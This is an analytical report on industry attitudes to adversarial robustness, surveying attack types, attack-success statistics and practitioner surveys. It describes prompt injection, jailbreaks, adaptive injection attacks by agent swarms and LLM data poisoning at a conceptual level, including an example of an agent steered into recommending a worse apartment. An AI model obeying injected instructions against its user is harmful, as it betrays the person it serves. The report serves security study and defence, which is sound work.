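# Why AI developers put capability ahead of security against attacks: industry attitudes to adversarial robustness

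## Attacks on AI systems and what it means to give security priority

Adversarial robustness is how well an AI system keeps behaving as intended when someone deliberately tries to make it fail. The study of such attacks and the defences against them is called adversarial machine learning, and it is older than the current wave of AI products. In 2004 researchers showed how to get messages past simple statistical spam filters. In 2013 two groups independently found a general method for fooling neural networks, the kind of model behind most of today's AI. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), counted more than 11,000 papers on the subject between 2021 and July 2024.

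Surveys and interviews show that most companies that build or use machine learning have little defence against attacks on it. People disagree about why. Some blame ignorance, and some think the companies have judged correctly that few attackers exist. Others point to the price of defences, or to markets that reward whoever releases a product first. The largest developers can reply that they have already changed. To judge between these explanations, one needs to know what the attacks are and what a company would do if it took them seriously.

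### The attacks

A conventional program follows rules that a person wrote, while a machine-learning model follows a statistical pattern it learned from examples. An attacker can therefore also target the pattern and the examples.

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input so that a trained model gives the wrong output. The altered input is called an adversarial example. Researchers got an image classifier to misread road signs by putting black and white stickers on them, although a human driver would still have recognised the signs.

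In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with training data to change how the resulting model behaves. In the mid-2010s, as Vassilev and colleagues recount, attackers sent Gmail millions of emails to try to shift what its spam filter accepted as normal. Large language models learn from text collected across the internet, and an attacker may need to contribute only a tiny share of it to poison them. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports experiments on models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). About 250 poisoned documents compromised all of them to a similar degree, even though the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

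Extraction and inference attacks use a model's answers without changing the model. With enough queries, an outsider can build a working copy of the model or find out something about its training data. Models tend to fit the records they were trained on more closely than other records. If a hospital trains a model on patients with one rare disease, an outsider who detects that closer fit for a neighbour's record learns that the neighbour has the disease.

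A jailbreak is a user input that gets a language model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. A trivial example would be a chatbot that was trained never to swear but swears when the user asks it to play a pirate.

In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, such as a web page or an email, and the system follows them against its user's interests. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) gives the example of a person who asks an AI to research apartments. One listing contains text telling the AI to pick that listing regardless of the person's stated preferences, and the AI recommends a worse apartment. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the underlying flaw is that a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. This flaw matters most for AI agents, which are models that act through tools such as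 a browser or an email account.

People draw the line between jailbreaks and injections in different places. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, define a jailbreak by its target, the model's safety training, and an injection by its mechanism, which is to override instructions the model ought to trust. By that definition, a user can also inject directly, for instance by persuading a shop's support bot to recommend a competitor. Discussions of agent security usually concern indirect injection, where a third party plants the text and the user is the victim.

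### Average error and error under attack

Developers ordinarily grade a model by how often it is wrong on typical inputs. Write f for the model, x for an input and y for the right answer. The expression 1{…} equals 1 when the statement in the braces is true and 0 when it is false, and E means the average over the inputs the model will meet. Then

ordinary error = E[1{f(x) ≠ y}].

An attacker does not send typical inputs. If d stands for a change the attacker is able to make, the relevant quantity is

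robust error = E[max over allowed changes d of 1{f(x+d) ≠ y}].

When measuring robust error, an input counts as a failure if even one allowed change would produce a wrong answer. Suppose a classifier misreads 4 of 100 unaltered photographs of road signs, and for another 50, some arrangement of stickers would make it misread the sign. Its ordinary error is 4% and its robust error is 54%. Robust error can never be lower than ordinary error, because leaving the picture alone is one of the allowed changes, but a team can reduce ordinary error year after year without reducing robust error. Vassilev and colleagues report that systems optimised for accuracy alone tend to do poorly on robustness.

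Testers define what is "allowed" with a threat model, a statement of who the attacker is, what they want, and what they can see and change. It specifies, for example, whether the attacker may alter a few pixels or cover half the sign, and whether they can inspect the model's internals or only submit queries and read the replies. A robustness figure means very little without a threat model.

The maximum in the formula is also hard to measure, because nobody can try every possible sticker. Testers can run only the attacks they have, and other attacks might succeed where those fail, so measured robust error is a lower bound on the true figure. Researchers have repeatedly published defences that held against known attacks, and others soon broke them with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. In one exercise that Vassilev and colleagues describe, a single team got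 around 13 published defences.

### Repeated attempts

With language models and agents there is often no single right answer to compare against, so testers report an attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. A rate of 1% sounds reassuring. But attackers can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

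1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. After 300 attempts it is 95%. A defence that cuts the success rate tenfold, to 0.1%, lowers the chance after 100 attempts to about 10%, but it returns to 63% after 1,000, so the defence is a modest obstacle where attempts are cheap and automated.

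The calculation assumes that attempts are independent. Real attempts are not, so the chance of a breach can be higher or lower than calculated. It can be lower because some targets are more vulnerable than others. If one task in a hundred always falls to an attack and the other 99 never do, the average success rate is 1%, but a hundred attempts on a randomly chosen task also succeed only 1% of the time. Figures that Anthropic published in February 2026 for Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer through its graphical interface, show a similar pattern. As VentureBeat reported, a single prompt injection succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. If attempts were independent, the chance of a breach would exceed 98% by the twentieth attempt, but it was 78.6% after 200.

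Varying an attack is also more productive than repeating it. In an experiment with a small open model, *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) found that varied attempts were close to independent. It estimated a 99.6% chance of at least one success in ten varied attempts, compared with 93.6% when the attacker sent the same prompt each time.

But attackers can also learn from failed attempts. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran prompt injections, most of them found on live websites, unchanged against seven AI models acting as browser agents. They then let an automated attacker revise each failed injection based on the agent's response, for up to 64 attempts per task. The table compares their results for four of the models with what 64 independent attempts at the original success rate would have produced.

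| Target model | Original injection succeeds | 64 independent attempts would give | Measured, up to 64 revised attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 73% | 30.66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 27% | 65.23% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 85% | 92.87% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 32% | 95.41% |

The formula greatly overestimates how vulnerable Claude Sonnet 5 is and greatly underestimates how vulnerable Kimi K2 is. Worse, the one-attempt figures rank the models misleadingly, because GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2 look almost equally safe until someone adapts the attack.

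The attacker's skill matters as much as persistence. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a Google DeepMind report, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) used 16 cooperating AI agents to search for injections across 100 scenarios. The injections had harmless goals, such as getting an assistant that had just booked a tutoring session to log somebody's blood pressure. Google's Gemini 4 Argon model withstood 150 queries in every scenario when weaker Gemini models ran the attack. When Gemini 4 Argon itself was the attacker, the model withstood 150 queries in 87% of scenarios and the full budget of up to 320 in 66%. If every query had the same chance of success, the second figure would have been about 74%, so later queries succeeded somewhat more often than earlier ones. The researchers had switched off the defences that Google runs outside the model, so these figures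 describe the model alone.

The formula also doesn't account for the defender, who may notice repeated suspicious messages and close the account. "Attack success rate" also has more than one definition. *DUMA-Bench* (2026), a test of agent security, divides successful attacks by all attempts, whereas Chen and colleagues count the tasks on which at least one of up to 64 attempts worked. A reader comparing two companies' percentages needs to know which definition each company used and how many attempts it allowed.

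### Three groups called "industry"

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, train the most capable general-purpose models. They can change the models themselves, and millions of strangers can send queries to those models.

Many more companies train smaller models of their own. Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, interviewed 21 practitioners, most of them at such companies, whose work included forecasting sales, valuing property and sorting maintenance photographs. The attacks relevant to them are mainly evasion, poisoning and extraction, and jailbreaks hardly arise. Some of their models never receive input from outsiders.

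Deployers use or build on a model they did not train. They inherit its weaknesses and usually cannot retrain it, but they decide what it may read and do, which greatly affects how vulnerable it is to attack. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6, which often fell to attacks when working through a graphical interface, withstood all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. Giving an agent access to both customers' files and the open web is therefore a security decision, even if the deployer does not think of it as one.

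A bank that trains its own fraud detector and rents a chatbot belongs to two of these groups, but a finding about one group can't be assumed to apply to another. Interviews with people who forecast sales in 2023 are weak evidence of how OpenAI tests an agent in 2026, and vice versa.

### Evidence of priority

A company prioritizes security when it gives up something else it wants for the sake of security, so the best evidence is what it has given up.

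The most obvious signs that a company gives security priority are the staff and budget it assigns to it, preferably measured against what it spends on making its models more capable. A security team of fifty is a much larger commitment for a firm of two hundred than for a firm of ten thousand. Testing before release also counts, provided the testers use adaptive attacks and a bad result can change the launch. A company may also accept lower accuracy, slower answers or more interruptions in exchange for security. OpenAI describes an agent that asks for confirmation before completing a purchase and, on sensitive sites, pauses if the user switches to another tab. Users will notice both interruptions if the product was sold on its ability to work unattended.

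A delayed release is even stronger evidence that a company gives security priority, since the delay costs revenue and lets competitors in. But companies delay products for many reasons and seldom give all of them. The last measure is a named owner, someone whose job includes the model's security and who has the authority to hold up a launch. Without one, the other measures tend to depend on whether individual employees care about security.

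Stated concern is a different kind of evidence, because a manager can tick "very concerned" on a questionnaire without committing money or moving a deadline. Mink and colleagues began from the observation that companies regard the attacks as serious, yet nobody deploys the defences. OpenAI's account of prompt injection contains both kinds of evidence. OpenAI states its concern by calling the problem a research frontier, and it also reports thousands of hours of red-teaming (attacks by testers working on the company's behalf), which required resources. The significance of that commitment is hard to judge without knowing what OpenAI spent on everything else.

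A firm can score low on all these measures without being negligent. For example, a firm whose forecasting model takes only the firm's own accounts as input might sensibly spend nothing on defending against evasion attacks.

Surveys can also be confusing because "AI security" can refer to three different activities. A preliminary draft of NIST's Cyber AI Profile, guidance for organisations that was open for comment until January 2026, calls them Secure (protecting AI systems), Defend (using AI to protect everything else) and Thwart (resisting attackers who use AI). Only Secure covers adversarial robustness, and it also includes ordinary break-ins, such as the theft of a model file with a stolen password. A company that has bought an AI filter for phishing emails and trained its staff to recognise faked voices can truthfully report heavy investment in AI security, even if it has never tested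 any of its own models against attacks.

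## What machine-learning practitioners say in interviews and questionnaires

Since about 2020, researchers have asked people who build machine-learning systems whether they protect those systems against attacks. The samples are small, and most of the answers predate ChatGPT, so they mainly describe the early 2020s.

### Protection and staff at 28 organisations

In the earliest of these studies, *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives* (2020), Microsoft researchers Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations, including very large companies, small businesses, non-profits and government bodies. At each one they spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for securing the infrastructure, who were sometimes the same person. Eighteen of the organisations had more than 1,000 employees. Most worked in fields where security matters, such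 as cybersecurity, health care and banking, and their machine-learning projects were relatively mature, so one might expect them to be better prepared than the average company.

Even so, only 3 organisations reported that they secured their machine-learning systems, and 22 reported that they did not. The remaining three, all government bodies, gave no usable answer. The paper's introduction gives the number without the right tools as 25 out of 28, which is correct only if the three government bodies are counted as unprotected. Kumar and colleagues also use the figure of 22 interchangeably for organisations that did not secure their systems and those that lacked the right tools to do so. These are slightly different, since a company can try to secure a model with poor tools.

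All 28 organisations considered the security of their AI important to the business. Only six, all large organisations or government bodies, were ready to assign staff to the problem, and only five said they had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning. If priority means giving something up, willingness to assign staff is a better measure of it than stated importance. One security analyst was busy with targeted phishing emails and malware, and thought that attacks on models looked "futuristic".

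Others assumed that somebody else had dealt with the problem. Many security analysts believed that popular toolkits for building models, such as TensorFlow and PyTorch, were already secure against these attacks. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the analysts were reasoning from ordinary software, where they could expect Google or Facebook to have tested a library's security. That reasoning is unreliable for machine learning, because a toolkit does not determine what a model learns from its owner's data. One respondent, whose organisation rented machine learning as an online service, expected the provider to supply robust algorithms.

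The interviewers also asked which single attack would harm the organisation most.

| Attack | Times chosen |
|---|---|
| Poisoning | 10 |
| Model stealing | 6 |
| Model inversion (recovering training data from a model's answers) | 4 |
| Backdoor (a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave) | 4 |
| Membership inference (finding out whether a record was in the training data) | 3 |
| Adversarial examples | 2 |

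The numbers add up to 29, although each of the 28 organisations could choose only one attack. Adversarial examples, the subject of most academic work at the time, were chosen least often among the attacks that received any votes. Poisoning's ranking may be due to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began posting abuse within a day of its launch because Twitter users had sent it abusive messages. One financial technology company mentioned Tay when explaining its worry that its own system might recommend unsuitable products.

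The study left out start-ups, and most of the organisations were in the United States or Europe. Kumar and colleagues describe the sample without explaining how they chose it. That matters because Microsoft sells machine-learning services, and some of the 28 organisations may have been customers who hoped for help.

### How well practitioners knew the attacks

For *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems* (2021), Boenisch, Battis and colleagues asked individuals related questions in an online questionnaire from July to October 2020. They advertised it on their institutes' websites, on social media and in machine-learning groups on Reddit and LinkedIn, and did not pay participants. Of the 1,471 people who followed the link, 94 finished the questionnaire. Excluding students left 83 practitioners, 64 of whom worked in Europe.

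The questionnaire described four attacks: poisoning, evasion, inversion and impersonation, in which the attacker imitates somebody's data to gain access as that person. Of the respondents, 24% had never heard of any of them. More than half knew of this type of attack, but only 10–20% had taken measures against it. (The body of the paper says that this 10–20% had carried out an attack themselves, but the question was about defences.) Up to half had used general precautions such as access control or cleaning the training data. Few had tried adversarial training, in which developers train a model on adversarial examples so that it learns to resist them.

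Sixty-five percent of respondents rated the security of their models as important or very important, but they were hardly more aware of attacks and defences than the others were. The correlation between rated importance and awareness was 0.07, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Respondents learned the questionnaire's subject at the start, so some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

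Boenisch and colleagues concluded that awareness was low, partly on the basis of a score that combined respondents' familiarity with 13 attacks and defences. Much better evidence is that a quarter of respondents had heard of none of the attacks. The score cannot show that awareness was low, because the researchers set 0 at the least aware respondent and 1 at the most aware. The median of 0.39 only means that the typical respondent was somewhat closer to the bottom of this group than to the top, and a group of experts could produce the same median.

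The score is more useful for comparing respondents with each other. Awareness rose with years of experience in machine learning (a correlation of 0.36), and people who built their own models or tools scored higher than people who only applied existing ones. The researchers found no significant effect of academic degree or company size. Only 30% of respondents had learned about the subject at university, while nearly three-quarters had learned about it through practice.

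It is also hard to tell how the respondents' knowledge of security compares with that of practitioners in general. People who volunteer for a security questionnaire are probably more interested in security than their colleagues. But more than half of the respondents used machine learning for academic research, some of them alongside other work, and an unprotected model is much less worrying in a university laboratory than in a system that approves loans. The respondent whose remark became the paper's title had never thought about security "mainly because they are research oriented rather than production oriented systems".

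Respondents in companies of various sizes reported that nobody looked after the security of their models. Some relied on cloud companies for security, as Kumar and colleagues' respondents did. One stored data and trained models with Google and Amazon, and wrote, "I hope their default security support is enough".

### How practitioners imagine an attack

A questionnaire can show that someone recognises the word "poisoning" without showing what they think it means. Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2022) investigated this in *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* by interviewing 15 practitioners for about 40 minutes each. A mental model is a person's internal picture of how something works. The researchers asked participants to draw their machine-learning system and mark where someone might attack it, and only afterwards showed them examples of attacks.

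Two multinational companies refused to take part after internal risk assessments, so all 15 participants came from European firms with fewer than 200 employees. Seven of them shared an employer with at least one other participant. The date of the interviews is uncertain because Bieringer and colleagues place them in 2019 but also say that the COVID-19 pandemic forced them online.

Fourteen participants reported which goals were on their company's checklist for AI. Performance was on 13 of the lists, privacy on seven, security and explainability on six each, and fairness on four. This is the closest the academic studies come to comparing capability and security directly. It is still weak evidence, because a checklist doesn't show what a company does when two goals conflict.

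In the interviews, participants often confused attacks on machine learning with ordinary break-ins. One thought that an evasion attack would require knowledge of the company's keys. Another thought that an outsider could infer who was in the training data only by logging in to the company's computers, although the attack requires only the ability to query the model. A third took "backdoor" to mean malicious Python code. Someone who believes that every attacker must first break in will also believe that a good password policy protects the model.

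Some firms had defences without knowing it. Several participants had people check the model's inputs or outputs, or retrained the model on difficult cases. Both practices can make attacks harder, but most of these firms used them to improve accuracy. A survey that counted such practices as security measures would therefore overstate how many firms had chosen to defend against attacks.

Five of the 15 participants did not mention attacks on machine learning until the interviewers did. Seven doubted that anyone would have the motive or ability to attack them, and four regarded the problem as someone else's responsibility. A participant whose company let users upload images did not worry about poisoning because they had seen little abuse so far. Yet six participants felt uncertain about the subject once it came up, and some asked the interviewers about defences afterwards. One participant had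 already seen criminals, who had probably never heard of adversarial machine learning, exploit gaps in AI systems to commit partly automated fraud.

### Attacks experienced and measures taken

Several of the same researchers ran a larger survey to find out how common such experiences were. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) reports anonymous answers from 139 people, most of whom worked in industry. The researchers recruited participants through their own contacts and direct messages in online communities for machine-learning practitioners. One community was devoted to a toolkit for testing robustness against attacks, so the sample probably knew more about the subject than practitioners in general. The sample also included up to 35 academics without industry experience.

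Twenty-four respondents (17.3%) had experienced a "circumvention" of their AI systems. The researchers also asked them to describe the most severe case.

| What the respondent described | Answers |
|---|---|
| Evasion or poisoning | 5 |
| Data breach | 6 |
| Another security problem, such as stolen computing power | 4 |
| Too little detail to classify | 9 |

Only three of the five cases in the first row look like deliberate attacks on machine learning, and they came from about 2% of the sample. In one, job seekers spammed a recruitment system to improve their chances. In another, workers sabotaged the labelling of training data because they feared that automation would replace them. The third was a vague report of models "being retrained to provide false outputs". The other two cases involved self-driving vehicles that misread images, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused the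 errors on purpose.

The true share may be higher. Someone who had suffered both a data breach and an evasion attack would have described only the worse of the two, and nobody can report an attack they didn't notice. In answer to a later question, one respondent described what was clearly an attempt at evasion, in which users tested different comments against the company's spam and abuse filters and shared what they learned.

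About half of respondents rated the risk of an attack on their AI systems in the following year as low or very low, and 17% rated it high or very high. Before mentioning any particular attack, the researchers asked respondents to name the most pressing security challenges in their AI work. They sorted the replies by topic, allowing several topics per reply, and counted 21 mentions of attacks on machine learning, 35 of ordinary security and 52 of data problems such as leaks. Only seven replies named poisoning, and three named evasion.

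When respondents rated individual attacks, they considered poisoning the most relevant, much as the organisations in Kumar and colleagues' study had. But poisoning always came first in the questionnaire, and Grosse and colleagues suspect that people had tired by the time they reached the later attacks. The questionnaire also included an invented attack, in which training data deletes a model that nobody has trained yet. Respondents rated it far below the real attacks, which suggests that most of them read the descriptions, although a few were very concerned about it.

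Grosse and colleagues also asked survey respondents which of seven security measures their organisations used. They then used a regression, a statistical model that relates an outcome to several factors at once, to identify which factors were associated with having more measures. Organisations had more if the respondent had experienced a circumvention or expected an attack, or if the models had been in use for longer. The number of employees made no detectable difference.

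Read cautiously, this suggests that organisations with longer experience of running AI, and of things going wrong with it, have more procedures. The data don't support the more specific claim that companies defend themselves once somebody attacks their models. Most of the circumventions that respondents described clearly enough to classify were not attacks on machine learning, and the seven measures included general practices such as documentation, written guidelines and having a human in the loop, which some of Bieringer and colleagues' participants had adopted for other reasons. The direction of cause is also unclear, since a company that tests and monitors its systems is more likely to notice an incident.

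### Whether training raises concern

If practitioners neglect these attacks because they have never learned about them, training should change their attitudes. Among Grosse and colleagues' respondents, the 40 who said they had taken a course in adversarial machine learning considered every real attack more relevant than the other 99 did. Their organisations also had slightly more security measures, 3.45 on average compared with 2.72.

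The evidence for the second difference is weaker than the main text suggests. Researchers usually report a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two things were unrelated, and by convention they call a result significant if the value is below 0.05. The main text gives 0.0024, but the appendix gives 0.05, which is the figure that fits the published test statistic. The paper reports dozens of such tests, so a borderline result could easily be due to chance. Grosse and colleagues point out that concern may also lead to knowledge, because worried people take courses.

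Working with sensitive data did not seem to have the same effect as training. The 18 respondents from health care were no more concerned than the others about membership inference.

Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, also examined the link between background and concern, using a survey of 12 professionals. They recruited some participants through posters at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity and the rest through a message board for alumni of their university, so the survey is older than its publication date suggests. Five of the 12 had encountered a security problem in a machine-learning project, and about two-thirds thought that security measures would affect a model's accuracy more than its speed or general performance.

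The researchers also reported that people with a background in cybersecurity or privacy were more concerned about attacks. They based this on Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples. The test calculates how often chance alone would produce a split at least as unlikely as the one observed, with the totals fixed.

Of the 12 participants in the study by Kakkad and colleagues, four considered security "extremely relevant" to machine learning, seven considered it "moderately relevant", and one saw it as relevant but saw no interdependence between the two fields. Seven of the 12 had studied cybersecurity, and Kakkad and colleagues report a significant association between that background and participants' views (p = 0.035). The correct value is 0.07, which is above the conventional limit of 0.05. There are 792 ways to choose which seven of the 12 had studied cybersecurity, and 28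 of them produce exactly the observed split. The reported figure is 28 divided by 792, but the test also requires counting the 29 arrangements that belong to even less likely splits, which gives 57 divided by 792.

The same correction, applied to their published tables, removes all three of the links that they report as significant.

| Participants' background | Reported value | Correct value |
|---|---|---|
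| Years of experience in cybersecurity | 0.017 | 0.80 |
| Education in cybersecurity | 0.035 | 0.07 |
| Education in privacy | 0.001 | 0.73 |

The one result that comes close to significance is in the wrong direction. Only one of the seven people who had studied cybersecurity called security "extremely relevant", compared with three of the five who had not. It is also doubtful that the test measured concern about attacks. Kakkad and colleagues say they measured it with a question about whether machine learning is "essential" today, but the categories in their tables match a different question, about how relevant security is to the field.

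Even with correct arithmetic, the study's results would be unreliable, because with 12 people a single answer can change them. If one of the seven had chosen "extremely" instead of "moderately", the value for cybersecurity education would have been 0.15 instead of 0.07. Only a very large effect of training would show up reliably in a group this small, so the survey isn't evidence against one either. Kakkad and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is too small to generalise to the industry. They also wrongly describe Boenisch and colleagues' questionnaire, which had 83 respondents, as interviews with 72 people.

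### Whom the studies leave out

The larger studies agree that practitioners express more concern about attacks than their defences suggest, and that they find ordinary security problems more pressing. This agreement deserves some weight because the researchers used different methods and reached different people, but the studies are not fully independent. The papers by Bieringer et al. and Grosse et al. share their first two authors, and the later survey took its list of attacks from Kumar et al.'s ranking. The studies also relied on participants' descriptions of their own behaviour, and none of the researchers tested whether the systems could withstand an attack.

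Language models are almost absent from this research. The questionnaires cover poisoning, evasion, theft and leaks of training data, but not jailbreaks or prompt injection. Even Kakkad and colleagues, who discuss prompt injection when introducing the subject, asked participants about their work with regression models, decision trees and neural networks. Some newer research on AI agents covers the broader topic of quality assurance. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (2026) found that quality assurance for agents is common but covers their workflows unevenly. But quality assurance includes looking for ordinary faults, so a team can do a lot of it without attacking its own agent.

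The most important gap is that none of the studies reports on frontier developers as a group. A few of their employees may have answered the anonymous questionnaires, but the published results would not show this. Grosse and colleagues, for instance, put every organisation with more than 500 employees into one category. The refusals that Bieringer and colleagues received suggest one reason for the gap. A large company takes a risk when it lets outsiders ask where its systems are weak, so it may refuse whether its defences are good or bad.

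## What organisations using AI report about securing it

Two large surveys from late 2025 give very different impressions of how carefully organisations secure the AI they use. In the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), 64% of respondents said their organisation had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deployment. In the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), only 24% of businesses using, adopting or considering AI had practices to manage its security risks.

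### The gap between 64% and 24%

The World Economic Forum used answers from 804 people in 92 countries. About two-thirds were top executives, including 105 chief executives and 316 chief information security officers (CISOs), who run their organisations' security. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology drew a random sample of 2,112 businesses and weighted their answers to match the UK business population. Leaving out sole traders, 81% of UK businesses have fewer than ten employees and about 3% have 50 or more. Interviewers asked to speak to the person most responsible for cyber security. In the smallest firms, this person was often the owner or chief executive and had an IT role in only 3% of cases.

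| | World Economic Forum | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
|---|---|---|
| Fieldwork | August to October 2025 | August to December 2025 |
| Question, shortened | Do you have a process to assess the security of AI tools before deploying them? | Do you have specific cyber security practices or processes to manage the risks from using AI? |
| Who answered it | All respondents | The 31% of businesses using, adopting or actively considering AI |
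| Yes | 64% (40% review periodically, 24% review once) | 24% |
| No | 29% | 69% (38% may introduce them within a year, 31% have no plans) |
| Don't know | 7% | About 7% |

The fieldwork overlapped, so timing doesn't explain the gap. A little of it arises because the British figure includes firms that had no AI to secure yet. The 31% consists of 21% that had adopted AI tools, 4% that were adopting them and 6% that were only considering it. Even if every firm with practices had already adopted AI, the rate among adopters would be 24% × 31/21, or about 35%, which still leaves a gap of at least 29 points.

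Organisation size probably explains much of the rest of the gap between the two headline figures. The department also asked how much businesses consider cyber security when buying new software of any kind, which is close to the World Economic Forum's question. Only 22% of all businesses considered it "to a large extent", compared with 69% of those with 250 or more employees, a wider gap than the one between the headline figures. The Forum counts employers with up to 1,000 staff as small, so many of its respondents probably work for organisations that the British government would call large.

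The questions also differ. The Forum's is about assessing a tool's security, while the British one is about continuing practices. A manager who reads a supplier's security documents once, before signing the contract, can answer yes to the Forum but may have no practice to report to the British interviewers. A firm that forbids staff to paste customer records into ChatGPT has a practice, but may never have assessed ChatGPT's security. Neither question covers whether anyone has tried to attack the system.

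The British figure is the better guide for businesses in general. It implies that about 7% of all UK businesses have security practices for AI. But the department counted any use of AI "at any level and for any task", so a five-person firm where somebody drafts letters with ChatGPT counts as a user, though it may not need much protection. A small utilities or manufacturing business told interviewers that its only AI was a "very restricted" chatbot on its website. The Forum's figure is more relevant to large organisations with a security department, but it may be too high even for them, since security chiefs were often describing their own work.

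The answers about buying software suggest why many firms do so little about security. The most common answer, from 38% of businesses, was that security was not a major concern because they bought from large or established companies. Some practitioners in the earlier studies trusted Google and Amazon for the same reason. Other firms buy software despite knowing about a security problem. An interviewee at a medium-sized wholesale or retail firm had pointed out that a new customer-management system did not support multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password), but "it still didn't stop us adopting it". The firm chose function over security, although the interviewee did not describe the system as an AI product.

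### Whether more organisations now assess AI tools

The Forum's figure of 64% is up from 37% a year earlier, in its *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2025* (2025). The earlier survey had only 321 qualified respondents, so at least 60% of the later respondents were new. In random samples of these sizes, a 27-point rise would be far too large to put down to chance, but neither sample was random, and a change in who answered could have produced part of the rise. More organisations probably assess AI tools than a year before, but the data can't show that the share nearly doubled.

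The 24% who review a tool only once should also count as weaker evidence of good security than the 40% who review periodically, because suppliers of AI services often replace the underlying model within months, and an assessment of the old model may not hold for the new one.

The World Economic Forum also asked respondents which security issue related to generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content) worried them most. Data leaks came first, at 34%, followed by attackers' growing capabilities, such as better phishing and deepfakes, at 29%. Only 13% chose the technical security of the AI systems themselves, up from 5% a year earlier. Much of the work that organisations call AI security may therefore go into controlling what staff upload and resisting criminals who use AI.

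The Forum asked respondents whether each of seven cyber risks had increased, decreased or stayed the same, and 87% said that AI vulnerabilities had increased. This was the highest share for any of the risks; for fraud and phishing it was 77%. The Forum misstates the result when it writes that 87% identified AI vulnerabilities as the fastest-growing cyber risk, because respondents did not rank the risks by how fast they were growing.

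Official statements also make British firms' intentions sound firmer than they were. The department's bulletin says 38% of the businesses were "planning to implement" security practices for AI in the next 12 months, but the answer these businesses chose was that they "may implement" them.

### What firms mean by security practices for AI

The British Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI Cyber Security Survey* (2024) is based on telephone interviews with 350 businesses in January and February 2024. Of the 239 already using AI, 40% had security practices specifically for AI, 47% had none and 13% were unsure.

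The 40% and 24% figures come from different samples, so they don't show that the share with practices fell in under two years. The 2024 survey covered selected sectors, and 30% of the firms had 50 or more employees. Only 3% of the businesses that interviewers called completed an interview, and the department warns that the results do not represent British business. The firms that took part were also unusually careful. A third had carried out penetration testing, in which a firm pays or assigns people to try to break into its systems, compared with 11% of businesses in the 2023 breaches survey. Even in this security-conscious group, 47% had done nothing specific about AI.

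Interviewers asked the 150 firms that had such practices, or intended to have them, what the practices were.

| Practice | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Don't know | 29% |
| Firewalls for AI | 27% |
| Not sharing personal data with third parties | 19% |
| An external provider | 9% |
| Passwords or login protection | 7% |
| Policies on how staff use AI | 7% |
| An AI product that detects attacks | 5% |

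"Firewalls for AI" could mean filters on a model's inputs and outputs, or ordinary network firewalls. A product that uses AI to detect attacks protects the rest of the company, not the AI. No published answer includes testing a model against attacks. The department notes that some interviewees did not work in IT, which may be why so many couldn't describe their own firm's practices.

Firms that had no AI security practices and did not plan to adopt any gave several reasons. Fourteen percent had not considered it or felt they knew too little about it. Another 14% said they used AI for nothing sensitive, which is a sound reason if true. A further 11% thought their AI use was too limited to justify special measures, and 10% thought their general security already covered it. No single explanation for the low priority stands out from these answers, since ignorance and a judgement that the risk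 is small were equally common.

Firms that bought finished AI products were less likely to have security practices for AI (31%) than firms that paid someone else to develop AI for them (63%, though this group had only 35 firms). Buyers of finished products might reasonably leave security to the supplier, but most of the 350 firms surveyed did not name any security feature they expected AI companies to build in: 39% expected none in particular and 33% were unsure. The most common expectation was data protection and privacy, at 11%, and only 2% mentioned protection against hacking. Some firms may have taken security for granted or been unable to name a feature on the telephone. Even so, an AI company would hear very little demand for robustness from customers like these.

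### Which parts of an AI system security teams protect

*My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report* (Zeltser, 2026) summarises a survey of more than 300 security professionals that the security specialist Lenny Zeltser ran with Sounil Yu. Respondents most often secured AI with general-purpose tools and processes that their organisations already had, followed by features built in by AI and cloud providers, controls that their organisations had built themselves, and lastly products made specifically for AI security.

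General-purpose security tools are good at tasks such as keeping intruders out of the server that holds a model, but less suited to stopping prompt injection, which doesn't require the attacker to break in.

Zeltser and Yu also asked respondents which parts of their AI systems had security controls set up specifically for them. Such controls were least common for the parts that make agents work. These include the orchestration layer, which is the software that connects a model to tools and data, and runtime data, which includes the prompts, retrieved documents and stored memories that pass through an agent. Injected instructions enter through runtime data. Agents' identities, the credentials that give them access to other systems, also tended to lack such controls.

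Runtime data and agent identities were also respondents' biggest worries, so at least among these professionals, the lack of controls isn't simply because they don't know the risk. The lack of controls may be less serious than it sounds, because a company that manages its agents' credentials with its existing login system has some protection but no dedicated control.

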